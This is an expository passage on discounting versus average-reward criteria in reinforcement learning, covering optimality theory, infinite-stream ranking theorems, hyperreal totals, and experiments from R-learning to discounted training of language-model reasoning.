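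Boone and Tuynman prove that such an algorithm can stop in finite time exactly when the problem has only one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if its average reward and bias satisfy the average-reward optimality equation. At θ = 0, the policy that settles in room 1 has an average reward of 2, with biases of 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. The policy that settles in room 2 also has an average reward of 2, with biases of −2 in room 1 and 0 in room 2. Both satisfy the equation, so the problem has two Bellman-optimal policies, although only one is Blackwell optimal.

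The same condition applies at every order of the hierarchy. Although average-reward optimality is a weaker standard than Blackwell optimality, certifying that a policy meets it is impossible in exactly the same problems.

Accepting a nearly optimal policy helps, and Boone and Tuynman suggest doing so. In the two rooms, a wrong choice when θ is zero loses the agent 1 or 2 in reward, once. If θ is 0.001, an agent that settles in room 1 loses 0.001 per step, which matters only if it runs for thousands of steps. The impossibility therefore affects proofs of exact optimality much more than the rewards an agent can expect to earn.

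### Games between two players

The compromise also works in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, as long as only one player moves in each state and both can see the state. These perfect-information games always have Blackwell-optimal policies and a threshold. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP, and Allamigeon and colleagues use this fact to extend all their bounds to these games.

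The worst cases may be rare. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies deterministic games in which an adversary picks the rewards and random noise then changes them slightly. Its algorithm restarts policy iteration with the discount factors 1 − e⁻¹, 1 − e⁻², 1 − e⁻³ and so on, so the effective horizon grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each restart. The expected running time is polynomial in the size of the game and the parameters of the noise, although every known deterministic algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

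Noise helps because it makes near-ties, such as the one between 1 and 1.001 per step, unlikely. The result does not extend to games with chance, since earlier work had found MDPs on which policy iteration remains slow after such noise.

If both players move at the same time, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. In the Big Match, one player picks 0 or 1 each day and the other tries to guess the number, scoring 1 for a correct guess. The game continues as long as the guesser says 0. The first time the guesser says 1, that day's score repeats forever. For every γ, the guesser can secure an average of 1/2, after multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ, by saying 1 with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ) each day. This probability is about 9% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. The best policy changes with every increase in γ, so no policy is optimal for all values close to 1. As γ approaches 1, these policies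 approach never saying 1, which scores nothing against an opponent who always picks 1.

The required horizons can also be far longer in simultaneous-move games. Allamigeon and colleagues note that even for average reward, they can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits for ten states.

The Big Match at least has the same value for every γ. In 2016, Bruno Ziliotto constructed a game without this stability. It has finitely many states and actions, the players see only shared signals about the state, and the value, scaled by 1−γ, keeps oscillating as γ approaches 1. Because the scaled values have no limit, no discount factor is close enough to 1 to settle the value of such a game.

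## Whether every pair of reward streams can be ranked without discounting

Average overtaking can compare any two streams from stationary policies in a finite MDP, but not every pair of streams. Since the 1960s, economists have asked whether a better criterion could, usually with generations in place of time steps. A complete undiscounted ranking exists, but no one can write it down.

The economists ask for a ranking that meets two of the conditions Jonsson uses. Raising the reward at any step must make a stream better, and swapping the rewards at two steps must leave it equally good. Discounting meets only the first condition, because a reward is worth less at a later step. Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that these conditions describe a perfectly patient agent, one that wants more reward but does not care in which order any finite number of rewards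 arrive.

### No numerical score meets both demands

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking can meet both demands and also be continuous. Continuity means that if no stream in a sequence is better than some stream x, then the sequence's limit is not better than x either. A sequence approaches a limit in this sense when the largest difference between a stream and the limit at any time step shrinks to zero along the sequence.

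We can show the conflict with a stream x that contains every fraction from 0 to 1 in some order. For any positive whole number n, we move the 1 to the step that held the 0, and move each of 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n to the step that held the fraction 1/n larger. This only rearranges n + 1 rewards, so the new stream is exactly as good as x. One step has gained 1, and n steps have lost 1/n each. As n grows, the loss at each step shrinks to zero, and the new streams approach a copy of x with its 0 raised to 1. By continuity that copy is no better than x, but by the first demand it is strictly better.

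Continuity looks like the condition to give up. The n small losses add up to 1 however large n is, so they exactly cancel the gain. Someone who counts every step equally has no reason to ignore these losses just because each one is small.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in 2003 and still found an impossibility. No function can give every stream a real number as its score, with higher scores for better streams, and meet both demands. The proof needs only streams of 0s and 1s:

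1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order: q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let u(r) be the stream with a 1 at step i if qᵢ is less than r, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Let u⁺(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. By the first demand it scores higher than u(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.
3. Now take a larger number s. The stream u(s) has a 1 wherever u(r) does, and also at infinitely many other steps, those whose fractions lie between r and s. Move the extra 1 in u⁺(r) to one of these steps, which by the second demand leaves its score unchanged. By the first demand, u(s) then scores higher.
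4. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, no two gaps overlap, and each contains a fraction. But the fractions fit in a list and the real numbers do not, so there are not enough fractions to go round.

*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result to von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion. Although this criterion leaves many pairs of streams unranked, no real-valued score can preserve the rankings it does make.

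The theorem casts some doubt on Koopmans's derivation of impatience, which assumed that every stream has a numerical score. Any score that always rises when a reward rises must also change when some pair of rewards is swapped, so assuming such a score already rules out treating all times equally. The theorem matters less in a single finite MDP. It requires uncountably many streams, whereas a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and we can always number those from worst to best.

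### A ranking that exists but that no one can write down

A ranking does not need scores, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both demands exist. Zame sketches the argument, which starts from a partial ranking that puts stream u above stream v if we can rearrange finitely many of u's rewards so that u is never worse than v and is better in at least one position. This ranking puts 0, 3, 0, 0, … above 2, 0, 0, 0, …, but it can't compare 3, 0, 0, 0, … with 2, 2, 0, 0, …. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one.

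If the streams could be put in a list, we could extend the ranking one pair at a time. We would take the first unranked pair, rank either stream higher, add whatever follows from that decision, and go on to the next pair. There are too many streams to list, so the proof uses the Axiom of Choice. Under this axiom of set theory, one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even with no rule for picking. The proof therefore shows that a complete ranking exists, but not which of two streams it puts higher. Some complete rankings put 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and others do the reverse.

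Zame proved that no other argument can get around this. Suppose the rewards of two streams are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the probability that the first stream ranks higher is well defined. Swaps don't affect the ranking, and any event that finite rearrangements cannot affect has probability 0 or 1, so this probability must be 0 or 1. The second stream is equally likely to rank higher, and the two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0 and almost all pairs tie. Some stream therefore ties with almost every other.

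We can now add a small fixed amount to the reward at each step, with the amounts shrinking so fast that more than half of all streams stay below 1 after the increase. The raised streams are strictly better than the originals, so they can't tie with the stream that the originals tie with. The originals and the raised streams would then be two separate groups, each containing more than half of all streams, which is impossible. The set of pairs in which the first stream wins is therefore non-measurable, meaning too irregular to have a probability.

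In 1970 Robert Solovay built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the usual axioms and a weaker version of the Axiom of Choice that is enough for most of economics and classical analysis. Since the ranking cannot exist in that model, those axioms are not enough to prove that it exists. Zame also shows that, even with the full axiom, no explicit description can be proved to define such a ranking. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result in 2010 by a different method, for streams of only 0s and 1s.

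One of Zame's theorems is wrong. It states that any ranking that treats all steps equally must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* gives a counterexample, a small change to Svensson's construction that produces a complete ranking in which almost no two streams tie. Zame had added the measures of two sets as if both sets were measurable. That step is valid in the proof above, which assumes measurability in order to refute it, but not in general. Zame's other theorems stand. A complete ranking can therefore place one stream strictly above the other in nearly every pair, though for most pairs no one can find out which stream ranks higher.

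### Infinite totals of different sizes

Another response is to keep the total but use a richer set of numbers. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many different sizes.

We can describe a real number by a sequence of fractions that approaches it, such as 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141, … for π. A sequence of real numbers describes a hyperreal in a similar way, but the sequence doesn't have to approach anything. The hyperreal 5 is 5, 5, 5, …. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number, which Ord writes as ω. It is larger than 1,000, or any other real number, because its entries exceed that number from some point on. Arithmetic works entry by entry, so ω + 5 is 6, 7, 8, … and 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …. Similarly, 1/ω is 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

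Ord sums an endless stream of rewards up to the ωth step, and treats the sequence of running totals as the total.

| Stream | Running totals | Ord's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| Ten 0s, then 2, 2, 2, … | Ten 0s, then 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω − 20 |
| 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, …, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | √ω, rounded down |

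The fourth row is the workshop's new machine, whose total is ω − 20 higher than the old one's. In the new machine's total, 2 is the gain and −20 is the bias from average-reward theory. Blackwell's formula for the discounted value, g/(1−γ) + h, has the same form, with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), in place of Ord's ω. The stream in the last row has an average reward of zero, so the average reward criterion would rank it equal to a stream of zeros. But its total is infinite, though smaller than any fixed fraction of ω.

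Starting one step late lowers the total by 1 in the third row because each delayed reward is 1. A delay lowers the total by more if the rewards grow, so the total for 0, 1, 2, 3, … is ω less than the total for 1, 2, 3, …. Ord answers people who think that moving every reward one step later should make no difference by noting that subtracting 1 from every reward gives the same delayed stream. Anyone who accepts the first demand has to call the delayed stream worse.

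### Alternating totals and the order of rewards

The construction needs a rule for when two sequences describe the same number. Two sequences that agree from some point on should count as equal, but this rule alone leaves many cases undecided. For example, the stream 1, −2, 3, −4, … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. These match the sequence for ω/2 + 1/2 at odd steps and the one for −ω/2 at even steps. To make every sequence a definite number, we have to decide which sets of steps count as "large" and treat two sequences as equal if they agree on a large set. For every set of steps, either the set or its complement must be large. The overlap of two large sets must also be large, and so must any set that contains a large one. A family of large sets that follows these rules and includes every set missing only finitely many steps is called a free ultrafilter.

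If the ultrafilter counts the set of odd steps as large, the stream is infinitely good, and if it counts the set of even steps as large, the stream is infinitely bad. Nothing about the stream favours either answer. One could call such totals undefined, or pick one ultrafilter and accept the resulting rankings, but Ord asserts only what holds for every ultrafilter. Whether this stream is better than nothing is then indeterminate, but raising one of its rewards by 7 certainly raises the total by exactly 7.

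Ord shows that the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter are exactly those of the overtaking criterion. Accepting only these comparisons therefore leaves the two streams in Denardo and Miller's example unranked for every c between 0 and 2. Average overtaking ranks more pairs and uses no infinite numbers. Ord suggests that averaging over ultrafilters might remove some of the indeterminacy, but no one has yet defined a suitable average. For 1, −2, 3, −4, …, the average would be 1/4, which is also the limit of the discounted sum as γ approaches 1.

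The order of the rewards also matters. Rearranging finitely many rewards doesn't change the total, but rearranging infinitely many can. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has a total of about ω/2, and spreading the same 1s out to every third step reduces it to about ω/3. Any method that meets the first demand must be sensitive to order in this way. If we raise every third reward of 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … to get 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, …, the new stream must be better, even though each stream is a rearrangement of the other, since both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s.

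Choosing one ultrafilter would rank every pair of streams and meet both demands, but no one can write down the resulting complete ranking. Alexander (2020) notes in *The Archimedean trap* that logicians have proved both that free ultrafilters exist and that no one can exhibit one, which "severely limits (if not completely ruins)" the practical use of hyperreal rewards. Switching to another number system would not help, because any rule that put every stream in a single order and met both demands would be a complete ranking, so the theorems of Zame and Lauwers would apply to it.

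Ord's totals are more useful for measuring than for ranking. They let us say how much better one stream is than another, and value a half chance of 2ω at ω. Ord concludes that infinite sums are a poor reason to start discounting, since discounting also changes how we compare finite outcomes. The method does not yet work for infinite rewards. It would give a stream with a reward of ω at every step a total of ω², but the stream 1, 3, 5, …, whose rewards are all finite, already has that total.

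### Rewards that real numbers cannot express

Alexander also wants infinite numbers for single rewards. Real numbers have the Archimedean property: if you keep adding the same positive amount, however small, you eventually pass any given number. Suppose a surgical robot could make an endless series of errors, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means a difference of at least 1, and killing the patient has a reward of −1,000, then by the 1,001st error at the latest, an error is penalized at least as heavily as killing the patient. Any other finite penalty for killing the patient has the same problem.

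Replacing an infinite reward with a very large finite one can change which action is best. Alexander shows this with two buttons. The red button always pays 1. The blue button pays an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on through the powers of 2, and nothing on other presses, so the agent should keep pressing it. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, then after the 1,048,576th press each further blue payment takes more than a million presses to reach, and the agent does better with the red button.

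Alexander considers two replacements for the real numbers that don't need an ultrafilter. Formal Laurent series are sums such as 5/ε − 2 + 3ε, where ε is infinitely small, and we compare two of them starting with their most infinite terms. A designer could use them to give killing the patient a reward of −1/ε. John Conway's surreal numbers are a far larger system that contains both Laurent series and hyperreals. Alexander finds them the most promising but hesitates to call them practical. A designer can also drop numerical rewards and tell the agent only which of two courses of action is better.

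Alexander infers from this that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence. That seems too strong. The surgical example works only if there are infinitely many grades of error. With a hundred grades, a reward of −1,000 for killing the patient leaves plenty of room to score the lesser errors above it. The button example shows a real failure only if some reward is worth any finite wait.

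### Discounting or a partial ranking

In the undergraduate dissertation *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* (2025), Enright concludes from these limits that no one has yet proposed anything better than discounting. The usual objection to discounting is that the position of a benefit should not affect its worth. Enright replies that every theory of infinite totals already makes order matter, so the objection cannot count against discounting alone. Enright also finds the choice of an ultrafilter more arbitrary than the choice of a discount rate, because it can determine whether a world is infinitely good or infinitely bad and no one's moral intuitions support it. Enright grants that the positive arguments for discounting are weak. In the blog post *My Dissertation*, Enright calls the dissertation's view "extremely unpopular" and avoids saying directly whether to believe it.

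The first argument equates two very different kinds of order-dependence. Reordering rewards can change an overtaking ranking only if infinitely many of them move, whereas discounting changes a stream's value whenever two unequal rewards are swapped. The case also relies on Enright's misreading of Zame's theorem as ruling out even explicit partial rankings. The theorem rules out only explicit complete rankings, and Zame lists overtaking among the explicit partial rankings that treat all generations equally.

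Enright prefers limit-discounted utilitarianism to the other methods. It ranks streams by the limit as γ approaches 1. Enright counts it as a form of discounting but concedes that one may reasonably ask how it differs from not discounting. It seems better to count it as an alternative to discounting, because it meets the swapping demand and no fixed γ does. Enright's disagreement with Ord and Jonsson is then mostly about what to call the method.

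A fixed discount factor can't rank every pair of reward streams either. Enright quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection that rewards can grow faster than discounting shrinks them. At γ = 0.9, any stream that grows by 20% per step has an infinite discounted total, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. This can't happen in a finite MDP, where rewards are bounded.

Discounting has much more serious drawbacks in ethics. At 2% a year, a rate that Enright reports as common among economists, one life today counts as much as about 20,000 lives 500 years from now. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, object that discounting is not impartial between people who live at different times. In a universe that is infinite in space as well as time, it might also require a second discount rate for distance. They consider these problems worse than the gaps in an undiscounted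 ranking.

A ranking that leaves some pairs of streams unranked may be enough. The streams 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … differ only at the first three steps, where the differences are −1, 1 and 1, so the first stream is better by 1. An agent whose choices affect only finitely many rewards can always compare its options this way, ignoring all later rewards, so it doesn't need a complete ranking of all streams.

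Tarsney and Wilkinson worry about choices that affect infinitely many people. In one of their examples, two possible populations have welfare levels of 2, 6, 2, 6, … and 3, 4, 3, 4, …. Each is better for infinitely many people, and because people have no natural order, the sum of the differences can be positive or negative depending on the order in which we add them. If these were an agent's reward streams, the order would be fixed. The first stream's cumulative lead would be −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and so on, and it would stay ahead from the fourth step.

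Some pairs of reward streams still can't be ranked, such as Jonsson and Voorneveld's pairing of a stream that has ever longer waits with a single reward of 0.9. A fixed discount factor γ ranks this pair, but the ranking keeps reversing as γ approaches 1, so the result depends on the choice of γ.

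## What experiments show about tuning or dropping the discount factor

Experiments show that the value chosen for a fixed discount factor, γ, can determine whether a program learns a good policy at all. Programs that maximise average reward don't need γ, and some of them learn well, but they have settings of their own. Few experiments isolate the effect of dropping γ from other changes.

### R-learning against Q-learning

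The first comparisons used small problems and simple programs. When Schwartz introduced R-learning in 1993, he reported "a great improvement over Q-learning in some simple cases". The two programs are good to compare because their main difference is that Q-learning discounts future value, while R-learning subtracts an average reward.

*To Discount or Not to Discount in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1994) followed with a case study of the same two methods. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) tested them on a grid whose moves had random outcomes and on a simulated robot. With fine-tuning, R-learning performed better than Q-learning on both tasks. Without it, R-learning was less reliable. Its results depended heavily on how the agent explored, and the agent could get stuck in a suboptimal limit cycle, repeating a loop that was worse than the best available behaviour.

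R-learning's update may explain how such a trap forms. Suppose one loop gives a reward of 1 per step and a better loop gives 2. If the agent stays in the first loop long enough, its estimate of the average reward settles at 1. The adjusted rewards then add up to zero on every lap, so the stored values stop changing, and the agent finds the better loop only if it explores. Q-learning also needs exploration, but it has no single estimate, shared by all states, that a bad loop can distort.

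Comparing fine-tuned R-learning with a rival method measures R-learning's best performance more than its ease of use. According to *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, several researchers preferred R-learning despite its convergence problems because average reward was closer to the problem they wanted to solve.

### Measuring the critical value

Dewanto and Gallagher measured how changing γ affects Q-learning on GridNav-25, a 25-by-25 grid without obstacles. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which gives +1. A new attempt then begins. The agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. When policies were judged by average reward, the critical discount factor was about 0.83. Higher values made the agent learn more slowly, and lower values made it settle on worse policies.

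A γ of 0.83 has an effective horizon of only about six steps, on a grid whose opposite corners are 48 moves apart. This short horizon is likely enough because all moves cost the same. If moves never slipped and the agent knew the exact values, moving towards the goal would be best at every positive γ. But thirty moves from the goal, a step towards it is better than a step away by only about 0.004 at γ = 0.83 and about 3.5 billionths at γ = 0.5. The measured threshold therefore probably depends on how small a difference Q-learning can detect, as well as on which policy has the highest discounted value.

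The threshold, or critical γ, also changed when Dewanto and Gallagher varied the number of states in a queueing task and in a chain of states, and when they varied a constant in the reward function of a third task. The changes followed no simple pattern. A γ tuned on a small version of a task may therefore be wrong for a larger one.

The experiments also covered methods that adjust a policy gradually. For three small problems, the scores of policies with two adjustable parameters were plotted. When γ was well below the critical value, the highest-scoring policy was not the one with the best average reward. The policy with the best average reward still scored higher than its close neighbours, so a method that climbs towards higher scores could reach it from a lucky starting point. Around the critical value, the plots already looked much like those for average reward, and raising γ further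 brought little benefit.

That is a reason not to set γ much closer to 1 than necessary, but learning isn't always slow at high γ. Mustafin and colleagues ran value iteration with known probabilities at γ = 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on two test problems, one with nine states divided into "heaven", "purgatory" and "hell", and a random one with ten states. On both, each sweep multiplied the error by a roughly constant factor, which stayed well below 1 even at γ = 0.999. They measured error by its span, the difference between the largest and smallest errors across states, which leaves out any error that all the estimates share. Much of the slowness at high γ therefore comes from this shared error, which doesn't affect the choice of action. Q-learning estimates from noisy samples, so ignoring the shared error can't remove all of its delay.

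### Average reward with neural networks

Most current reinforcement learning methods store their estimates in a neural network instead of a table. A common set of tests uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which virtual robots learn to run, hop or swim. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) begins with one of these tests, Swimmer, and a popular discounted method, soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value, and rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour somewhat random.

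With the default γ of 0.99, SAC scored poorly on Swimmer. It could solve the task after γ was carefully tuned, but the result was very sensitive to the value chosen. The scores are averages over 30 runs with different random seeds, so one unlucky run can't explain them. Adamczyk and colleagues note that researchers often leave Swimmer out of their benchmarks. If researchers tend to leave out tasks on which the default fails, published results will make γ = 0.99 look safer than it is.

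Their average-reward version, ASAC, subtracts an estimate of the average reward at every step, as R-learning does. The free constant in the undiscounted values does not affect the choice of action here either. Each action's probability depends on the exponential of its value, and a constant added to every value cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

Adamczyk and colleagues compared ASAC with three earlier average-reward methods on six MuJoCo tasks, running each method with 20 seeds and scoring it by average return over ten test episodes. ASAC learned fastest and had the best final scores. The earlier methods did not meaningfully solve Walker, Ant or Humanoid.

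This is good evidence for ASAC but not for dropping γ, since none of the four methods in this comparison discounts. Adamczyk and colleagues attribute ASAC's advantage to its reward for random behaviour, at least on the tasks with many joints to control. The Swimmer result is more relevant to dropping γ, because the average-reward methods did well there while SAC failed with its default γ. But SAC also succeeded with a tuned γ, so dropping γ removed the need to tune it and did not necessarily improve performance.

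Earlier studies compared average-reward methods with their closest discounted counterparts. Adamczyk and colleagues report that researchers adapted TRPO and PPO, two standard policy gradient methods, to average reward in 2021. Both adapted versions did better than the originals on MuJoCo, and their advantage was clearest on tasks where the long term matters most. But they were also among the methods that failed on Walker, Ant and Humanoid in the 2025 tests, so an average-reward method's success depends on much more than its objective.

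*RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) adapts soft actor-critic in a similar way and proves that SAC's usual policy update also improves the average-reward objective. Adamczyk and colleagues learned of it only after submitting their paper and left a detailed comparison of the two methods to later work.

Dewanto and Gallagher compared two versions of Q-learning without γ on tasks that end. One maximised the undiscounted total reward for a single attempt. The other treated the task as an endless series of attempts and maximised the average reward per step. On two tasks, both reached the same final performance, but the average-reward version reached it sooner.

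However, the two objectives disagree on some tasks. An average-reward method may prefer a quicker route with a lower total reward, as with the robot that collects a bonus at its goal and starts again. This suits a courier who can start another delivery at once, but not one with a single delivery to make.

### Settings that take the place of γ

ASAC replaces γ with the average reward, a fixed reference value and a penalty for falling over. ASAC learns the average reward, but someone has to set the learning rate. It subtracts the reference value much as RVI Q-learning does, and this value needs no tuning. The penalty is the most troublesome of the three.

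When a virtual robot falls, the simulator puts it back at the start. An average-reward method treats this reset as one more step in an endless task, so without a penalty the robot might learn to fall because the reset puts it in a better position. Earlier methods subtracted a fixed penalty of 100 from the reward at each reset. ASAC uses a penalty about equal to the robot's average reward per step and updates it during training.

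Suppose a fast robot earns 5 per step and falls every 100 steps, while a careful one earns 4.5 per step and falls every 1,000. The penalty for falling can determine which policy is better.

| Penalty for each fall | Fast robot's average | Careful robot's average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.95 | 4.495 | fast |
| 56 | 4.44 | 4.44 | about level |
| 100 | 4.00 | 4.40 | careful |

With an adaptive penalty, the researcher doesn't have to guess a number for each task, but the penalty still reflects a judgement about how bad a fall is. Adamczyk and colleagues say that even defining the best reset penalty is an open question. One solution would be to use the real cost of a fall, such as the repair bill, just as a real breakdown risk can justify a particular γ, but a fall in a simulator may have no such cost.

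ASAC seems to need less tuning. Adamczyk and colleagues kept SAC's default settings and still got good results on all six tasks. They mostly used the original papers' settings for the three rival methods, so they did not tune ASAC more heavily than the others.

How fast a program updates its estimate of the average reward also sets a time scale. Suppose the best available reward rises from 1 to 2 per step after 10,000 steps. A plain average of all rewards so far takes another 10,000 steps to get halfway to the new level. An estimate that moves 1% of the way towards each new reward gets halfway in 69 steps, but it is noisier. This setting matters most when the environment changes. Unlike γ, it does not change which policy is best in a stable environment.

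Shtossel and colleagues study this problem for actions that take different amounts of time. They report better results than earlier average-reward methods on a two-state task and Bitcoin price data, both with unstable rewards. Their method averages reward rates with a modified harmonic mean, which does not always equal the average reward. If two actions each take a minute and earn 1 and 3, the average reward is 2 per minute, but the harmonic mean of 1 and 3 is 1.5. So the method may do well on volatile data partly because it gives less weight to unusually high rewards, rather than because it estimates the average more accurately.

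### When a shorter horizon guards against error

A low γ helps when values are only approximate, as in Tetris, and it can also help an agent that has learned from too little data. Nan Jiang and colleagues argued in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that when an agent plans with a model estimated from few observations, the model's errors accumulate over the steps it plans ahead, so a shorter horizon can lead to a better policy.

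Suppose a robot can use route A, which earns 1 per step, or route B, which earns 0.9. On both routes, each step has a 2% chance of breaking the robot for good. Route A is better, with an expected total of 50 against 45. Engineers don't know the risks, so they test the robot for 50 steps on each route, repairing it whenever it breaks. By chance, it breaks twice on A and once on B, so they estimate the risk at 4% per step on A and 2% on B.

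| Extra discount factor in planning | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 45 | B |
| 0.99 | 20.2 | 30.2 | B |
| 0.8 | 4.31 | 4.17 | A |

With γ = 0.8, the robot gives more weight to the difference in reward, which is known, and less to the difference in risk, which is only noise. Solving this shorter task therefore leads it to the right choice for the full task.

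The same protection can make the robot choose the worse route. If the risks really were 4% and 2%, route B would be better, but the robot with γ = 0.8 would still choose A. A low γ therefore makes most sense when data are scarce. After 50 tests, the estimated risk is typically off by about 2 percentage points, as much as the risk itself. After 5,000 tests, it is typically off by about 0.2 points, so the robot can look further ahead.

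The best γ for a learning program can therefore rise as the program gathers data. In a follow-up that Dewanto and Gallagher describe, Jiang and two co-authors used the structure of the problem to tighten the bound on the loss from a low γ. They stressed that raising γ does not always reduce this loss, which fits the earlier example of the split payment.

Dewanto and Gallagher suspect that a learner never needs the exact critical value of γ, only a value near it, because the learner's estimation errors also depend on γ. They still consider tuning γ crucial and difficult. Performance may rise and fall several times as γ increases, and can jump abruptly, so a search over a few values may miss the best one.

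### Discounting in language-model training

In language-model training, researchers started without discounting and then brought it back. A model that solves mathematics problems writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, then gives an answer. A common form of training gives a reward of 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Because responses have a length limit, the total reward is finite without discounting, and its expected value is the probability of a correct answer. Lee and Ryu observed that much language-model training already uses γ = 1.

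The undiscounted total, however, gives the same score to a correct answer of 200 tokens and one of 2,000. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use γ to break this tie. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses, the discounted score for γ near 1 is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)].

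Ayoub and colleagues prove that, in any finite set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal policy (one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1) has the highest accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses.

The longer the responses, the closer γ must be to 1. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 80% of the time and takes 300 tokens, and another is right 78% of the time and takes 200. The shorter way scores higher at γ = 0.999 (0.64 against 0.59), but the more accurate way scores higher at γ = 0.9999 (0.776 against 0.765). The order changes at an effective horizon of about 4,000 tokens. If both ways took a hundred times as many tokens, it would change at about 400,000.

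The training method discounts only the reward for correctness, and counts only tokens in the reasoning section. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. The method also penalises large changes to the model, because otherwise the model may learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

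Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without discounting:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
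| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons, by 13% to 43%, and accuracy barely changed in most. The evidence is strongest for GSM8K and MATH, where each figure averages three training runs, each evaluated ten times. The large accuracy gains on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 are less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to fewer than two more correct answers, and the training data for the two larger models included AMC problems from before 2023.

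Accuracy was preserved partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They reported results for the lowest value that did not reduce accuracy on the training problems. They tested this value on separate problems, so the results are not circular, but they show what a well-tuned γ can do rather than what happens with a value picked in advance. In a further experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening responses but could also make them less accurate.

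Ayoub and colleagues also let the discounted models generate more responses where necessary, so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens. That is fair if token count is the right measure of the resources used in training. But shorter responses allow more attempts for the same number of tokens, and the model gets feedback on whether each answer was right. Discounting may therefore have improved accuracy partly by providing more feedback for the same number of tokens. It can also provide a signal where undiscounted training has none. If every sampled answer to a problem is correct, all the answers get the same undiscounted score, but shorter answers still get higher discounted scores.

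This use of γ is easier to defend than a γ used only to make a sum converge, because tokens take time and money to generate, which is a reason to want fewer of them. A designer could instead subtract a small amount from the reward for every token, which Ayoub and colleagues regard as equivalent to discounting when the amount is small enough. However, a wrong answer scores 0 under discounting regardless of its length, so only the per-token penalty directly pushes a model to give up sooner on a problem it can't solve.

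### What a finite score can measure

Most of these experiments train for one objective and report another. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that researchers usually judge a program by its undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps, averaged over the last few runs. This score is closer to average reward than to discounted value. To measure discounted value without weighting the rewards, researchers would have to stop each run at random, with probability 1−γ after every step.

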